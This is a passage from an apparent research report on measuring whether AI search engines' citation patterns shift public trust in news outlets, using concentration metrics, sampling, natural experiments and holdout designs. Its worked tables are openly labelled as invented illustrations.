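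Sample size may also explain part of a surprising difference between AI engines and ordinary search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than both traditional ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT when compared with Google. Those three also supplied the fewest citations, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts contributed to the results for Gemini and Grok.

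Citations can become less concentrated across all queries without each user seeing more sources. In the same study, AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per response and traditional engines gave 10.3. An operator should track the number of sources per answer separately, because it affects how many outlets' names one person is likely to see.

### Random variation and real change

AI systems often cite different sources when asked the same question twice, because they generate text partly at random and may search with different words each time. Schulte and colleagues measured the overlap between the sources cited on consecutive days using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that appeared on both days divided by the number that appeared on either day. The averages for their four topics ranged from 34 to 42%, which means that a little over half of a typical list reappeared the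 next day. For comparison, two lists of ten sources with five in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 33%.

Almost all of that apparent change was chance. When the researchers repeated questions within 24 hours, the overlap was 32 to 43%, about the same as between days. Anyone who compared one Monday's citations with the next Monday's would therefore find many changed sources but learn almost nothing about a trend.

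Adding up citations over many questions reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT on nine consecutive days. In one SearchGPT sample about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5 to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (4.0 to 8.0%). The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from this sample which site the engine really cited more. A rise in outlet A's share from 4 to 6%, the example used earlier for the feedback slope, would be hard to see in a sample like this.

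A single day's data can mislead even when the analyst calculates an interval. National Geographic's website received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day, with an interval of 2.4 to 4.2%, but its share was close to zero on each of the next eight days. The interval accounted for variation among that first day's answers but not for variation between days.

Comparing each day only with the day before can miss a slow change. In Gemini's answers about bird feeders, the rankings of frequently cited sources had an average correlation of 0.87 between consecutive days, but the correlation between the first day and the last was only 0.69.

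The longest of these studies is Chen and Koudas (2026), *What Drives AI Citations?*. Its main dataset covers 651 questions about US home internet over 90 days, from June to September 2026, and contains 396,188 citations. The researchers checked whether pages that were cited often in one two-week window, compared with other pages on the same website, were also cited often in another. Within a window, 63 to 67% of the variation in citations between pages was repeatable rather than due to chance. The table shows how much of the variation two separate windows shared.

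| Engine | Two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

So the set of cited pages changes over a few months by more than the daily noise. But these figures are for pages, and people rate their trust in whole outlets. A newspaper's share of citations can stay the same while the model replaces its old articles with new ones, so outlet shares may well drift more slowly. The Perplexity figures also rest on relatively few citations, because Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

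Chen and Koudas also found that a common check for stability can miss this drift. They counted each page's citations on odd days and on even days, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. But both sets of days covered the whole summer, so a page that the engines cited heavily in July and never in September would have similar counts in both. Comparing odd with even days measures random variation between days, so detecting drift requires comparing early periods with late ones.

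### Rules for tracking a trend

An operator should begin with a fixed panel of questions that resembles real use, and ask them from accounts with no saved memory. If the panel needs updating, the operator should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to see how much of any jump comes from the new questions. A fixed panel won't reveal changes caused by users asking about different things. Those changes affect what people see, so the operator should also calculate the same measures from real traffic and compare the two sets of results.

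Each question needs several runs. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least eight per question when the aim is to track sources, and averages over two to four weeks. The total number of citations needed depends on the size of the change. For a rise in share from p₁ to p₂, an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

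citations in each period. For a rise from 4 to 6%, that is about 1,900 citations, or 270 answers with seven citations each. This assumes that every citation is an independent draw. Citations in the same answer tend to go together, so the real requirement is usually higher. Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, found that no single sample size suited all 30 combinations of platform and topic in a later dataset, which is a reason to run a pilot before choosing one.

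Samples from different periods should be the same size. If the panel produces 3,000 answers in March and 2,500 in April, the analyst can draw 2,500 of the March answers at random. The list of sources should also stay fixed, with a zero for each source the model didn't cite, at least when calculating the Gini index.

The analyst can calculate error bars for the change in concentration by resampling, also called the bootstrap. The analyst draws questions at random from the panel, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Each time a question is drawn, all its answers from both periods go into the new set. The analyst then recalculates the concentration in each period and records the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to compare the Gini indexes of different engines. Resampling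 single citations instead would make the intervals too narrow, because it would treat the citations in one answer as unrelated.

The operator also needs a dated record of every change to the model, the search system, the trust weights and the method of collecting citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that citation rates differed even between models from the same provider. Collection methods can matter as much, as the Icelandic test suggested. Schulte and colleagues had to remove from their data an OpenAI image server that their software had counted as a source. It made up 5.8% of ChatGPT's citations in part of the data.

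A *change-point test* can then look for the week when a series shifted. Suppose an operator has 52 weekly values of the effective number of sources. For every possible dividing week, the test compares the average before with the average after, allowing for the number of weeks on each side, and keeps the largest difference, such as a fall from 3.8 to 2.7 at week 30. Even pure noise has a largest difference, so the analyst shuffles the 52 values 1,000 times and finds the largest difference each time. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled series have a difference at least as large as the real one, the shift is significant at the 5% level.

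Shuffling single weeks assumes that neighboring weeks are no more alike than distant ones. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that neighboring weeks are more alike, so shuffling blocks of several weeks is safer but requires a longer series.

The date of a shift in concentration can help identify its cause. If concentration jumped in the week of a model update, the update is the first cause to suspect. A trust loop should instead produce a step each time new ratings feed into the weights. In the toy loop, each step is half as large as the one before. Such steps would not prove that the loop exists, because any change in the ratings alters the weights at those same times, including a change that the outlets earned by better reporting.

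### What a rise in concentration means for trust

Concentration measures how heavily the model's citations favor some sources, not whether anyone's trust has changed. In the five-source example, the largest source gained 15 percentage points of citation share and the next largest lost five. If each point of share added half a point to a source's rating, as assumed earlier, the gap between their ratings would widen by ten points. If citations had no effect on trust, the gap would not change, despite the same rise in concentration.

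A rise in concentration can also reflect a real difference in source quality. A model that stops citing careless websites will cite fewer sources, which most people would welcome. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations and also the largest proportion of high-quality news sources, at 96.2%, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. The quality scores combined ratings by fact-checkers and other experts, so they came close to audited quality. The comparison covers only three companies, but it shows that concentration and quality can occur together.

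Commercial arrangements are another possible cause. Liu and colleagues found that 24.4% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, went to websites that Baidu owned, 13.7 times the share those sites received on the other platforms. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. They caution that more permissive crawling agreements with the BBC would give some models an automatic advantage. If an AI company signs an agreement with one newspaper and loses access to its rival, the first newspaper's share of citations may rise sharply without any change in its quality or trust rating.

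The search system can also shift citations by itself. Chen and Koudas repeated their questions through ChatGPT's API and found that it cited only pages that its own search had returned. How often a page appeared in the search results and how high it ranked explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. A new search index could therefore concentrate citations on fewer sources even if the trust weights stayed the same.

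Concentration can also stay flat while the shares of individual sources change. If the two largest of the five sources swap their shares of 40% and 25%, every measure in the table stays the same, even though the loop may have pushed one source up and the other down. Something similar happened in Sielinski's nine days of data, where the overall distribution of citations kept nearly the same shape while individual sources moved up and down the ranking.

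*Turnover* can detect such swaps. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

turnover = ½ × (|change in s₁| + |change in s₂| + … + |change in sₙ|)

Turnover is 15% both when the two largest sources trade places and in the original example, where the largest source gained 15 points and the others together lost 15. Only the original example changed the concentration. Random variation produces some turnover even in a stable system, so the analyst should compare the figure with the turnover between two sets of answers from the same week.

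### Which moves first, share or rating?

Totals for the whole system can't link a change in citations to a change in trust, so the operator should track each source's citation share alongside its trust rating. If citations build trust, a source's share should tend to rise before its rating does. If the model merely follows public opinion, the rating should move first. If citations and trust reinforce each other, each should help predict the other.

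A lead-lag test, which economists call a Granger test, puts this into two equations. Write r for a source's rating, s for its citation share in percentage points, and t for the quarter:

rₜ = a + b·rₜ₋₁ + c·sₜ₋₁ + error

sₜ = d + f·sₜ₋₁ + g·rₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficient c is how many points higher a source's rating tends to be after a quarter in which its share was one percentage point higher, for a given earlier rating. The coefficient g describes the reverse relationship, from rating to share. If both relationships were causal and the weights equaled the ratings, c and g would roughly correspond to the two factors of the feedback slope.

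One outlet provides too little data, since two years of quarterly surveys give only seven pairs of consecutive quarters. A hundred outlets would give 700 pairs. The analyst can also subtract each quarter's average across all outlets, which removes changes that affect every outlet equally, such as those caused by new survey wording.

But a rise in citation share can precede a rise in trust without causing it. Suppose outlet A publishes an important investigation in March. The model finds it within hours, and A's share rises from 4% to 6% that week. Readers hear about the investigation from television and friends, and A's rating is six points higher in the June survey. The share rose three months before the measured rating, but the rating would have risen without any citations. Search systems respond to news much faster than surveys do, so this bias will be common, and it makes c look larger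 than the true effect.

Because ratings set the weights, finding that ratings predict later shares confirms only that the weights work. Setting the weights this way also makes c harder to interpret. If the weights alone determined a source's share, last quarter's share would mostly repeat an earlier rating, and an outlet whose reputation had been improving for years would seem to gain trust from its citations. The test is more informative when shares also change for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a new search index.

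Noise in the shares has the opposite effect and makes c look too small. If outlets' true shares vary by about one percentage point from quarter to quarter, and the estimates also have a standard error of one point, the estimated effect will be only about half its real size. For a source with a 5% share, a standard error of one point corresponds to about 475 independent citations per quarter, so a small panel of questions could hide a substantial effect.

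With large samples, an estimate of c close to zero with a narrow interval would be more informative than a positive one, because the most likely sources of bias, breaking news and long-running improvements in reputation, both push the estimate up. A near-zero estimate would therefore be hard to reconcile with a strong effect of citations on trust, unless something else was lowering the same outlets' ratings at the same time. A clearly positive estimate could come from the loop, from good journalism that the model cited before the public recognized it, or from both.

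## Can observation alone separate a better outlet from a more visible one?

Observation alone can only partly separate a better outlet from a more visible one. An operator can compare an outlet's rating with an independent measure of its quality, watch what happens when outside events change its citations, or try to reconstruct the ratings people would have given without the model. Each approach can rule out some explanations for a rise like outlet A's. But when researchers checked similar observational estimates against randomized experiments in advertising, the estimates were typically several times too high.

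### Measuring quality without asking the public

The most convenient measures of audited quality are expert ratings of whole websites, from organizations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In 2023 Lin and colleagues combined ratings from those two with an index of unreliable sites and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures what several ratings have in common. This gave each of 11,520 websites a score from 0 to 1. Yang used these scores to judge the outlets that AI search engines cite.

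The composite has no score for 512 of the 1,795 news outlets in Yang's data, and those 512 received 19% of the news citations. If they are mostly small, they may also be the outlets whose reputations a model could change most.

The list's age is a bigger problem for measuring drift. Yang applied scores from 2023 to citations from spring 2025, so an outlet that improved in 2024 kept its old score. An operator can use a fixed list to check whether a model cites good outlets, but not whether any outlet got better. Tracking changes requires the date of each expert review. If nobody reviewed an outlet between two trust surveys, the operator should record the change in its quality as unknown, not zero. Yang also divided outlets into high and low quality at a score of 0.5, which would be too coarse for tracking changes because an outlet that rose from 0.70 to 0.85 would stay in the same group.

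Correction records are more up to date but easy to misread. Suppose auditors check a sample of A's articles in each of two years and find 40 errors each year, of which A had corrected 10 in the first year and 30 in the second. A's accuracy stayed the same and its standards improved, but anyone who counted corrections as mistakes would conclude that A had become worse. The share of known errors that an outlet corrects is a better measure than the number of corrections, but it requires someone independent of the outlet to find the errors.

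A third method is to have people rate articles with the outlet's name, logo and bylines removed. Raters should judge articles from both years in one sitting and in random order, so that any change in how they use the scale affects both years equally. If article scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 articles from each year give a standard error of 2 points for the difference between the two years' average scores, and 200 from each year reduce it to 1 point.

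Blind ratings are useful here because a citation that readers never open can affect only their opinion of the outlet's name. If A's ordinary rating rises by six points and its blind rating by one, about five points of the rise come from something other than the articles. That could be the model's citations, an advertising campaign or a rival's scandal. Blind raters judge mainly what they can see on the page, so they may reward clear writing and miss a false claim.

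Users' reactions to the model's answers are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Yang analyzed 1,534 comparisons in which users chose between two AI answers that both cited news, and found no significant association between the quality of the cited outlets and which answer users preferred.

### Sorting outlets by quality and citations

Given a measure of quality, the simplest analysis sorts outlets into four groups by whether their audited quality rose during the year and whether their citation share rose. The table gives invented average changes in trust ratings for each group.

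| | Citation share did not rise | Citation share rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality did not rise** | +1 | +5 |
| **Quality rose** | +4 | +9 |

Outlets that rose in neither citation share nor quality gained one point, perhaps because people became more generous to the news in general. Outlets that rose only in citation share gained four points more than these outlets, and those that rose only in quality gained three more. Outlets that rose in both gained nine points, compared with the 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 expected if the differences simply added up.

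The extra point may have arisen because citations led more people to notice the better reporting. Better reporting can raise an outlet's rating only among people who come across it or hear about it, and citations may increase their number. If so, outlets with both advantages would have gained four points without the extra citations, so four of their nine points are intrinsic drift and five are model-induced.

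The same nine points could arise if outlets that improved a lot gained more citations than outlets that improved slightly. The group that gained in both quality and citations would then have had the largest improvements. The extra point could also easily be chance. With 25 outlets in each group and a standard deviation of 5 points in their rating changes, its standard error is 2 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 780 outlets per group. The four-point difference between the two groups whose quality did not rise is much easier to detect, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

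A slow quality index would inflate that difference. Suppose citation share rose for 100 outlets, of which 50 improved, and did not rise for another 100, of which 20 improved. The index detects only half of the improvements within the year. The group labeled "share rose, quality did not" then contains 50 unimproved outlets, which gained five points each, and 25 improved ones, which gained nine each. This group averages 6.3, while the corresponding group without a rise in share averages 1.3. The apparent effect of citations is five points instead of four, because improvements that the index did not detect were more common among outlets the model had begun to cite more.

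Even a perfect index would not rule out other shared causes of citations and trust, such as a big scoop. The table is therefore most useful for ruling out improvement as the only reason outlets gained trust, but it can't show that citations caused the rest of the gain.

### When outside events change the citations

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes the citations of some outlets for reasons unrelated to changes in their trustworthiness. Outages are the cleanest example, since a server failure has nothing to do with the quality of an outlet's journalism, but they are too short for any survey to detect their effect. Under the earlier assumption of half a point per percentage point, a 4% citation share adds two points to a rating over a year, so a one-day outage would remove about 0.005 points.

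Model updates last longer and can change citations sharply. An analyst could compare outlets that gained citations in an update with outlets that lost them. The comparison works best when the update is unrelated to trust, as with a new search index. An update that loads new trust ratings into the weights favors outlets whose reputations were already rising.

Publishers can also withdraw their content from AI answers. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to allow this for AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other generative AI. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) forbids Google to demote those publishers in ordinary search results. This helps an analyst, because withdrawing should then change little except the AI citations. Google had six months to comply with most of the order and nine months to add controls for single pages. It opened the main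 control to websites worldwide on August 31, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*.

The usual way to analyze such an event is *difference-in-differences*:

effect of leaving = (change in rating for outlets that left) − (change in rating for outlets that stayed)

Here are invented average ratings for 20 outlets that left and 60 similar ones that stayed.

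| | A year before | At departure | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 64 | 62 | 60 |
| Stayed | 58 | 58 | 59 |

After the departure, the first group lost two points and the second gained one, so the estimated effect of leaving is −2 − 1 = −3 points. If this estimate is right, the citations had been adding about three points to the ratings of the outlets that left.

The estimate depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had left. Nobody can observe that, but a *placebo test* can reveal warning signs by applying the same calculation to a period when the effect should be zero. In the year before the departure, ratings fell by 2 points for the outlets that later left and didn't change for the others, which gives a placebo effect of −2. Perhaps only one of the three points, then, is due to leaving. Another placebo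 test uses ratings from people who never see Google's AI answers. If their trust in the departed outlets falls just as much, something other than leaving probably caused the drop.

Publishers have good reasons to leave or stay, which makes the parallel-trends assumption doubtful. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" until Google released data on clicks. An executive at the Economist Group said its decision would depend on traffic and on how often its name appeared in AI answers, even when nobody clicked. Publishers that believe citations help their reputation will tend to stay. If they are right, the outlets that leave have the least to lose, and a study of them would understate the effect on other outlets.

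Leaving Google's AI search features may change more than an outlet's AI citations. Google sometimes places its Top Stories carousel, a row of news links from ordinary search, inside AI Overview. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* warns that a site that opts out could lose that placement too. By contrast, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that left to measure what the AI features had been worth. The test also found a possible increase in clicks on the site's regular listings. People may therefore keep seeing an outlet's name after it leaves, but elsewhere on the page.

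The outlets that stay are also affected, because the model cites them in place of those that left. If each of the 20 departing outlets had 1% of the citations and the 60 others took these over evenly, each would gain a third of a percentage point. If the effect on trust is linear, difference-in-differences would then overstate the effect of leaving by a third. Comparing the departed outlets with ones that rarely compete with them for the same questions would reduce this problem.

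The data for such a study are improving. International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google now shows site owners their clicks and impressions from its AI features by page, country and date. An analyst with these figures could calculate how much visibility each outlet gave up. Impressions probably matter more than clicks, since readers in an early check of ten sites clicked after 2.7% of appearances in AI features, compared with 7.1% in regular search. The CMA also plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls and what happens to their traffic. But somebody else would have to survey trust in each outlet, ideally starting before many publishers opt out.

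### Sources that only just missed a citation

Some near-random variation in which sources get cited arises without any special event. If a system cites the five highest-scoring sources for each question, the fifth source for one question might score 0.500 and the sixth 0.497. The system rates the two as almost equally suitable, but readers see the fifth and not the sixth. Comparing cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it is called *regression discontinuity*.

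*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a similar design for measuring how far a platform can steer its users. A platform's scores vary smoothly but its display slots are discrete, so a tiny change in the scores can swap two items on everyone's screen. The effect of that swap is a lower bound on the platform's power, since other changes might have larger effects. The paper's example is a regression-discontinuity study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an ad in the first position instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second position's click rate of about 0.023.

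Trust is harder to study this way than clicks. Every time an ad appears, someone either clicks or doesn't, but an outlet gets one rating that reflects many thousands of answers. Suppose an outlet receives 10,000 citations in a quarter and faces 1,000 contests that could have gone either way. Luck would typically change its number of wins by about 16, or 0.16% of its citations, far too little to move its rating.

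The design has a better chance if it compares people instead of outlets. An operator could survey 5,000 users whose question put A just above the cut-off and 5,000 whose question put it just below. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.4, and the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 1.1 points. A single citation may well change ratings by less than that, so the operator would need a much larger survey or people who had asked many questions where the same outlet fell close to the cut-off.

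Language models do not cite everything they retrieve, so the analyst should divide the difference in trust by the difference in the chance of a citation. If being just inside the retrieved set raises A's chance of a citation from 0 to 40% and trust in A by 0.2 points, the estimated effect of a citation is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points. The analyst should also check that the groups trusted A equally before they asked their questions. If they did not, the cut-off did not separate similar people.

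Hardt and colleagues also have to assume that what one viewer sees does not affect another viewer's behavior. This is reasonable for ad clicks but less safe for trust in a newspaper, which people discuss with each other. Even a sound estimate applies only to sources near the cut-off for being cited, not to an outlet like Reuters, which may be far above it.

### Reconstructing ratings without the model

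Another approach tries to remove the influence of the system mathematically. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from a single table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. They have no dates and no record of what the system recommended. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of true ratings and the recommender's contribution, and acknowledge that nobody can separate the two without strong assumptions. They make five:

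1. The recommender works from similarities between items, and its influence feeds back into the ratings it uses next.
2. An average probability can stand in for the unknown record of which recommendations each user followed.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall magnitude of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. A single number, α, sets the strength of the feedback, and each further round counts for less by another factor of α.
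5. The feedback dies out instead of taking over the ratings.

The rest is a short calculation. A singular value decomposition breaks the table into separate patterns of agreement, such as a tendency for people who like one thriller to like others. If a pattern has an observed strength of σ_obs, its strength without the recommender would be

σ_true = −1/(2ασ_obs) + √(1/(4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, the formula shrinks a pattern of strength 2 to 0.78, but shrinks one of strength 0.5 only to 0.41. It therefore attributes most of the stronger pattern to the recommender, but little of the weaker one. With news sources, the strongest pattern might well be political. People who trust one conservative outlet often trust others, for reasons that predate any AI system, and the formula would shrink that pattern too.

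In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method identified ratings that came from recommendations well, though it did worse when the table had more gaps. Sinha and colleagues then applied it to real data and calculated the share of ratings that showed signs of the recommender's influence.

| Dataset | Known feedback | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two versions) | None | 4–5% |
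| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Popularity of each song | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (three versions) | Recommender | 28–38% |

The datasets with recommenders score highest, which is encouraging. But the method flagged 11% of the MusicLab ratings when listeners could not see what others had downloaded, so a moderate score is weak evidence of a loop. The researchers also set α to 1 for every real dataset, so they assumed the strength of the feedback rather than estimating it.

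The third assumption, that the magnitude of A's ratings doesn't change, is the most awkward for source trust. It would be false if citations raised everybody's rating of A by six points. The method also returns ratings relative to each user's average, on an arbitrary scale. It might help identify suspicious outlets, but an operator couldn't use it to find out that A's rating would have been 62 instead of 66.

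Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on histories of what people saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current tastes, and a fixed formula turns those tastes into a probability of choosing each item on offer. The network learns by predicting the real choices. They can then simulate the same users under a different recommender, including one that picks at random, and see where the users' tastes end up.

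The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network estimated tastes almost as well as a benchmark given the true rules by which tastes changed. It also performed fairly well when they gave it a somewhat wrong formula for how users choose.

Its estimates of the shift itself were much less accurate. For the recommender trained on long-run engagement, the true distance from the random-recommender baseline was 8.6, but the learned model estimated 3.5. For the version with a penalty for shifting users, the true distance was 0.7 and the estimate was 1.5. The learned model correctly identified which system changed users more, but it understated the large shift by more than half and overstated the small one by a factor of about two.

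Applying this method to citations would require data from periods when the model cited sources in quite different ways. If it has always favored the same outlets, the data contain little evidence of what people would think otherwise. The formula linking tastes to choices would also be hard to apply, because people rarely click on citations and so reveal little about their trust. Repeated surveys of the same users could replace the clicks, but the analyst would still be relying on a simulation to estimate what people would think under conditions nobody had observed.

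### How far off observational estimates can be

Advertising offers the best test of whether better data and statistical methods can replace an experiment. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomized Facebook ad experiments, each with a group eligible to see an ad and a control group that was not. They then set aside the control groups and tried to estimate each ad's effect as an advertiser without an experiment would, by comparing eligible people who saw the ad with eligible people who didn't.

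They had more than 5,000 pieces of information to adjust for differences between the two groups, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how people would respond. One method, *propensity score matching*, compared people who had about the same predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, *double machine learning*, predicted who would see the ad and who would respond, then looked for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among people who saw it.

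| Type of outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method's median lifts were about three to five times as high as those from the experiments. Its result differed significantly from the experimental one in about three quarters of cases. Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, but not by enough to match the experiments reliably.

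Observational estimates were also large in cases where the experiments showed almost no effect. For one group of late outcomes, the median lift was 0.2% in the experiments, 29% with double machine learning and 38% with matching. This is a serious problem for research on source trust, where the true effect of citations could be zero.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Facebook chooses an ad for each person in a new auction, using information it typically does not keep for later analysis. People who see an ad therefore differ from people who don't in ways that even 5,000 variables fail to capture. An assistant with memory creates a similar problem, because it tends to cite outlets the user already likes.

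The errors were larger when a bigger share of people had seen the ad, probably because that left fewer people to compare them with. They were also larger for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. By analogy, the effect of citations on trust should be hardest to estimate for a famous outlet that the model shows to nearly everyone, and somewhat easier for an unfamiliar one.

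These results apply most directly to comparisons between users who did and did not see a source. They apply less to comparisons based on a model update or a well-chosen cut-off, where exposure is close to random. The advertising ratios may not apply to trust, but if they did, the true effect of citation share in the invented table would be about one point instead of four. An operator planning a randomized experiment should allow for that possibility, because detecting a one-point effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting a four-point effect.

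## How does a holdout population isolate the model's effect?

An operator can avoid many of the problems of observational estimates by deciding at random who sees the model's citations. The operator withholds the citations, or one feature of them, from a randomly chosen group of people, the *holdout population*, for a long period. The people who receive the citations as normal are the *exposed group*. Only chance separates the two groups, so they should start with similar opinions, hear similar news and use the rating scale in similar ways. If the exposed group's rating of an outlet then rises more than the holdout's, and by more than chance would explain, the model probably caused the difference.

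### Setting up the comparison

The operator first draws the holdout at random from its user accounts and asks both groups to rate the same list of outlets. The holdout then gets an altered version of the product, and everyone stays in the same group until the end of the test, perhaps a year later. Both groups then take the same survey again, in the same week and with the same wording. The estimate is

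model-induced drift = (change in the exposed group's rating) − (change in the holdout's rating)

This is the difference-in-differences method again. The parallel-trends assumption is much safer here than it was for publishers leaving Google's AI answers, because nobody chose their own group. Here are the results for outlet A.

| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 60 | 66 | +6 |
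| Holdout | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Difference | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model accounts for four of A's six points, and the other two are intrinsic drift. These figures describe the product's users, so the effect on a rating averaged over the whole public would be smaller.

The operator also has to choose what the holdout receives, and the options match the three baselines for "otherwise": no assistant, answers without named sources, or cited answers in a neutral order. People who lose the assistant will notice, and many will switch to another one. People who get answers without named sources may notice too, and because citations make readers trust AI answers more, they may use the product less. A neutral source order is the hardest change to notice, but the effect it measures may be small.

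An operator can run more than one holdout to separate the effect of showing sources from the effect of the trust weights. Suppose the holdout in the table received answers without named sources, and a second holdout received cited answers in a neutral order and ended the year at 65. Showing sources at all would then account for three of the four model-induced points, and the trust weights would account for the other one.

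To measure the model's full effect, the operator should assign people to the holdout or the exposed group when they first sign up. Someone who enters the holdout after using the model for two years has already seen two years of its citations. Comparing such people with the exposed group shows the effect of another year of citations, and perhaps how fast the old influence fades.

### What cancels out

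Most other possible causes of A's rise affect both groups equally, so the subtraction removes them. Both groups hear about a rival's scandal from television and friends. A new survey wording raises both groups' ratings. If A hires more fact-checkers, its own readers may notice, but they are equally common in both groups.

An improvement doesn't fully cancel out if the model helps people discover it. Suppose A's better reporting raises its rating by four points among people who notice it, and by the end of the year half of the holdout and three quarters of the exposed group have noticed. The improvement then adds two points to the holdout's rating and three to the exposed group's, so one point of the gap comes from the model bringing the improvement to people's attention. That point still counts as model-induced, even though A deserves it. If the holdout is only slower to notice the improvement,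 another survey six months later should show a smaller gap. Comparing the ratings with audited quality can show whether the citations moved them in the right direction.

Even after the subtraction, the result can also reflect changes in who rates A if, as in Facebook's survey, only people who know an outlet rate it. Suppose half of each group knows A at the start and rates it 60. The model then introduces A to another tenth of the exposed group, and these newcomers rate it 48. The exposed group's average falls to (50 × 60 + 10 × 48)/60 = 58, although nobody has lowered their opinion of A. The operator can avoid this by comparing changes only among people who rated A in the first survey, and should separately report the share of each group that knows A.

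### How many people it takes

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the smaller group. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is

√(σ²/number exposed + σ²/number held out)

With 18,000 raters in the exposed group, 2,000 in the holdout and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 0.47. The 95% interval for A's four points runs from about 3.1 to 4.9. The smallest effect the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.3 points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Doubling the exposed group would barely reduce the standard error, because the holdout contributes nine tenths of the variance.

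If the holdout had only 1% of the 20,000 raters, or 200 people, the smallest detectable effect would be about 4 points. The test would have missed A's true effect about one time in five. It would usually miss a one-point effect, the size that the advertising comparisons suggest an operator should plan for.

The required sample can be larger for two reasons. First, some people can't rate A because they don't know it. If only 30% know it, the 10% holdout provides 600 ratings of A and the smallest detectable effect rises to 2.4 points. Second, many users will never see A cited. If one user in ten outside the holdout sees it and those users' ratings rise by four points, the average outside the holdout rises by only 0.4. The operator can compare just the people who saw A with the people in the holdout who would have seen it, but this requires a record of what the model would have shown the holdout.

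Testing many sources at once creates false alarms. With 300 sources and a 5% significance level, about 15 would appear to have drifted even if the model had affected none of them. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each source needs a p-value below 0.00017. This raises the smallest effect the 10% holdout can detect from 1.3 to about 2.2 points.

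A less strict method by Benjamini and Hochberg allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share. The analyst sorts the 300 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × (its position)/300, and flags its source and all those before it as drifting. For example, to flag 30 sources, the 30th p-value must be at most 0.005. If the errors for different sources are independent, about 5% of the flagged sources should be false alarms on average.

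### Two holdouts at scale

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new users to a holdout group that sees almost no ads. By 2022 the group made up 0.5% of all users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In spring 2022 they surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and asked each whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum. A random 2% of participants could have their choice carried out for real money.

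The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference was not significant, and the study could reliably have detected a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. Yet people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A product change can therefore alter how people behave without detectably changing how much they value the product, so clicks and reading time would be poor substitutes for a survey of trust.

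The holdout was 0.5% of users but a quarter of the people surveyed, because the researchers invited its members at a much higher rate. A large AI company could also oversample its holdout. If it held out 1% of users but split 20,000 surveys equally between the two groups, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 4 points to 0.8.

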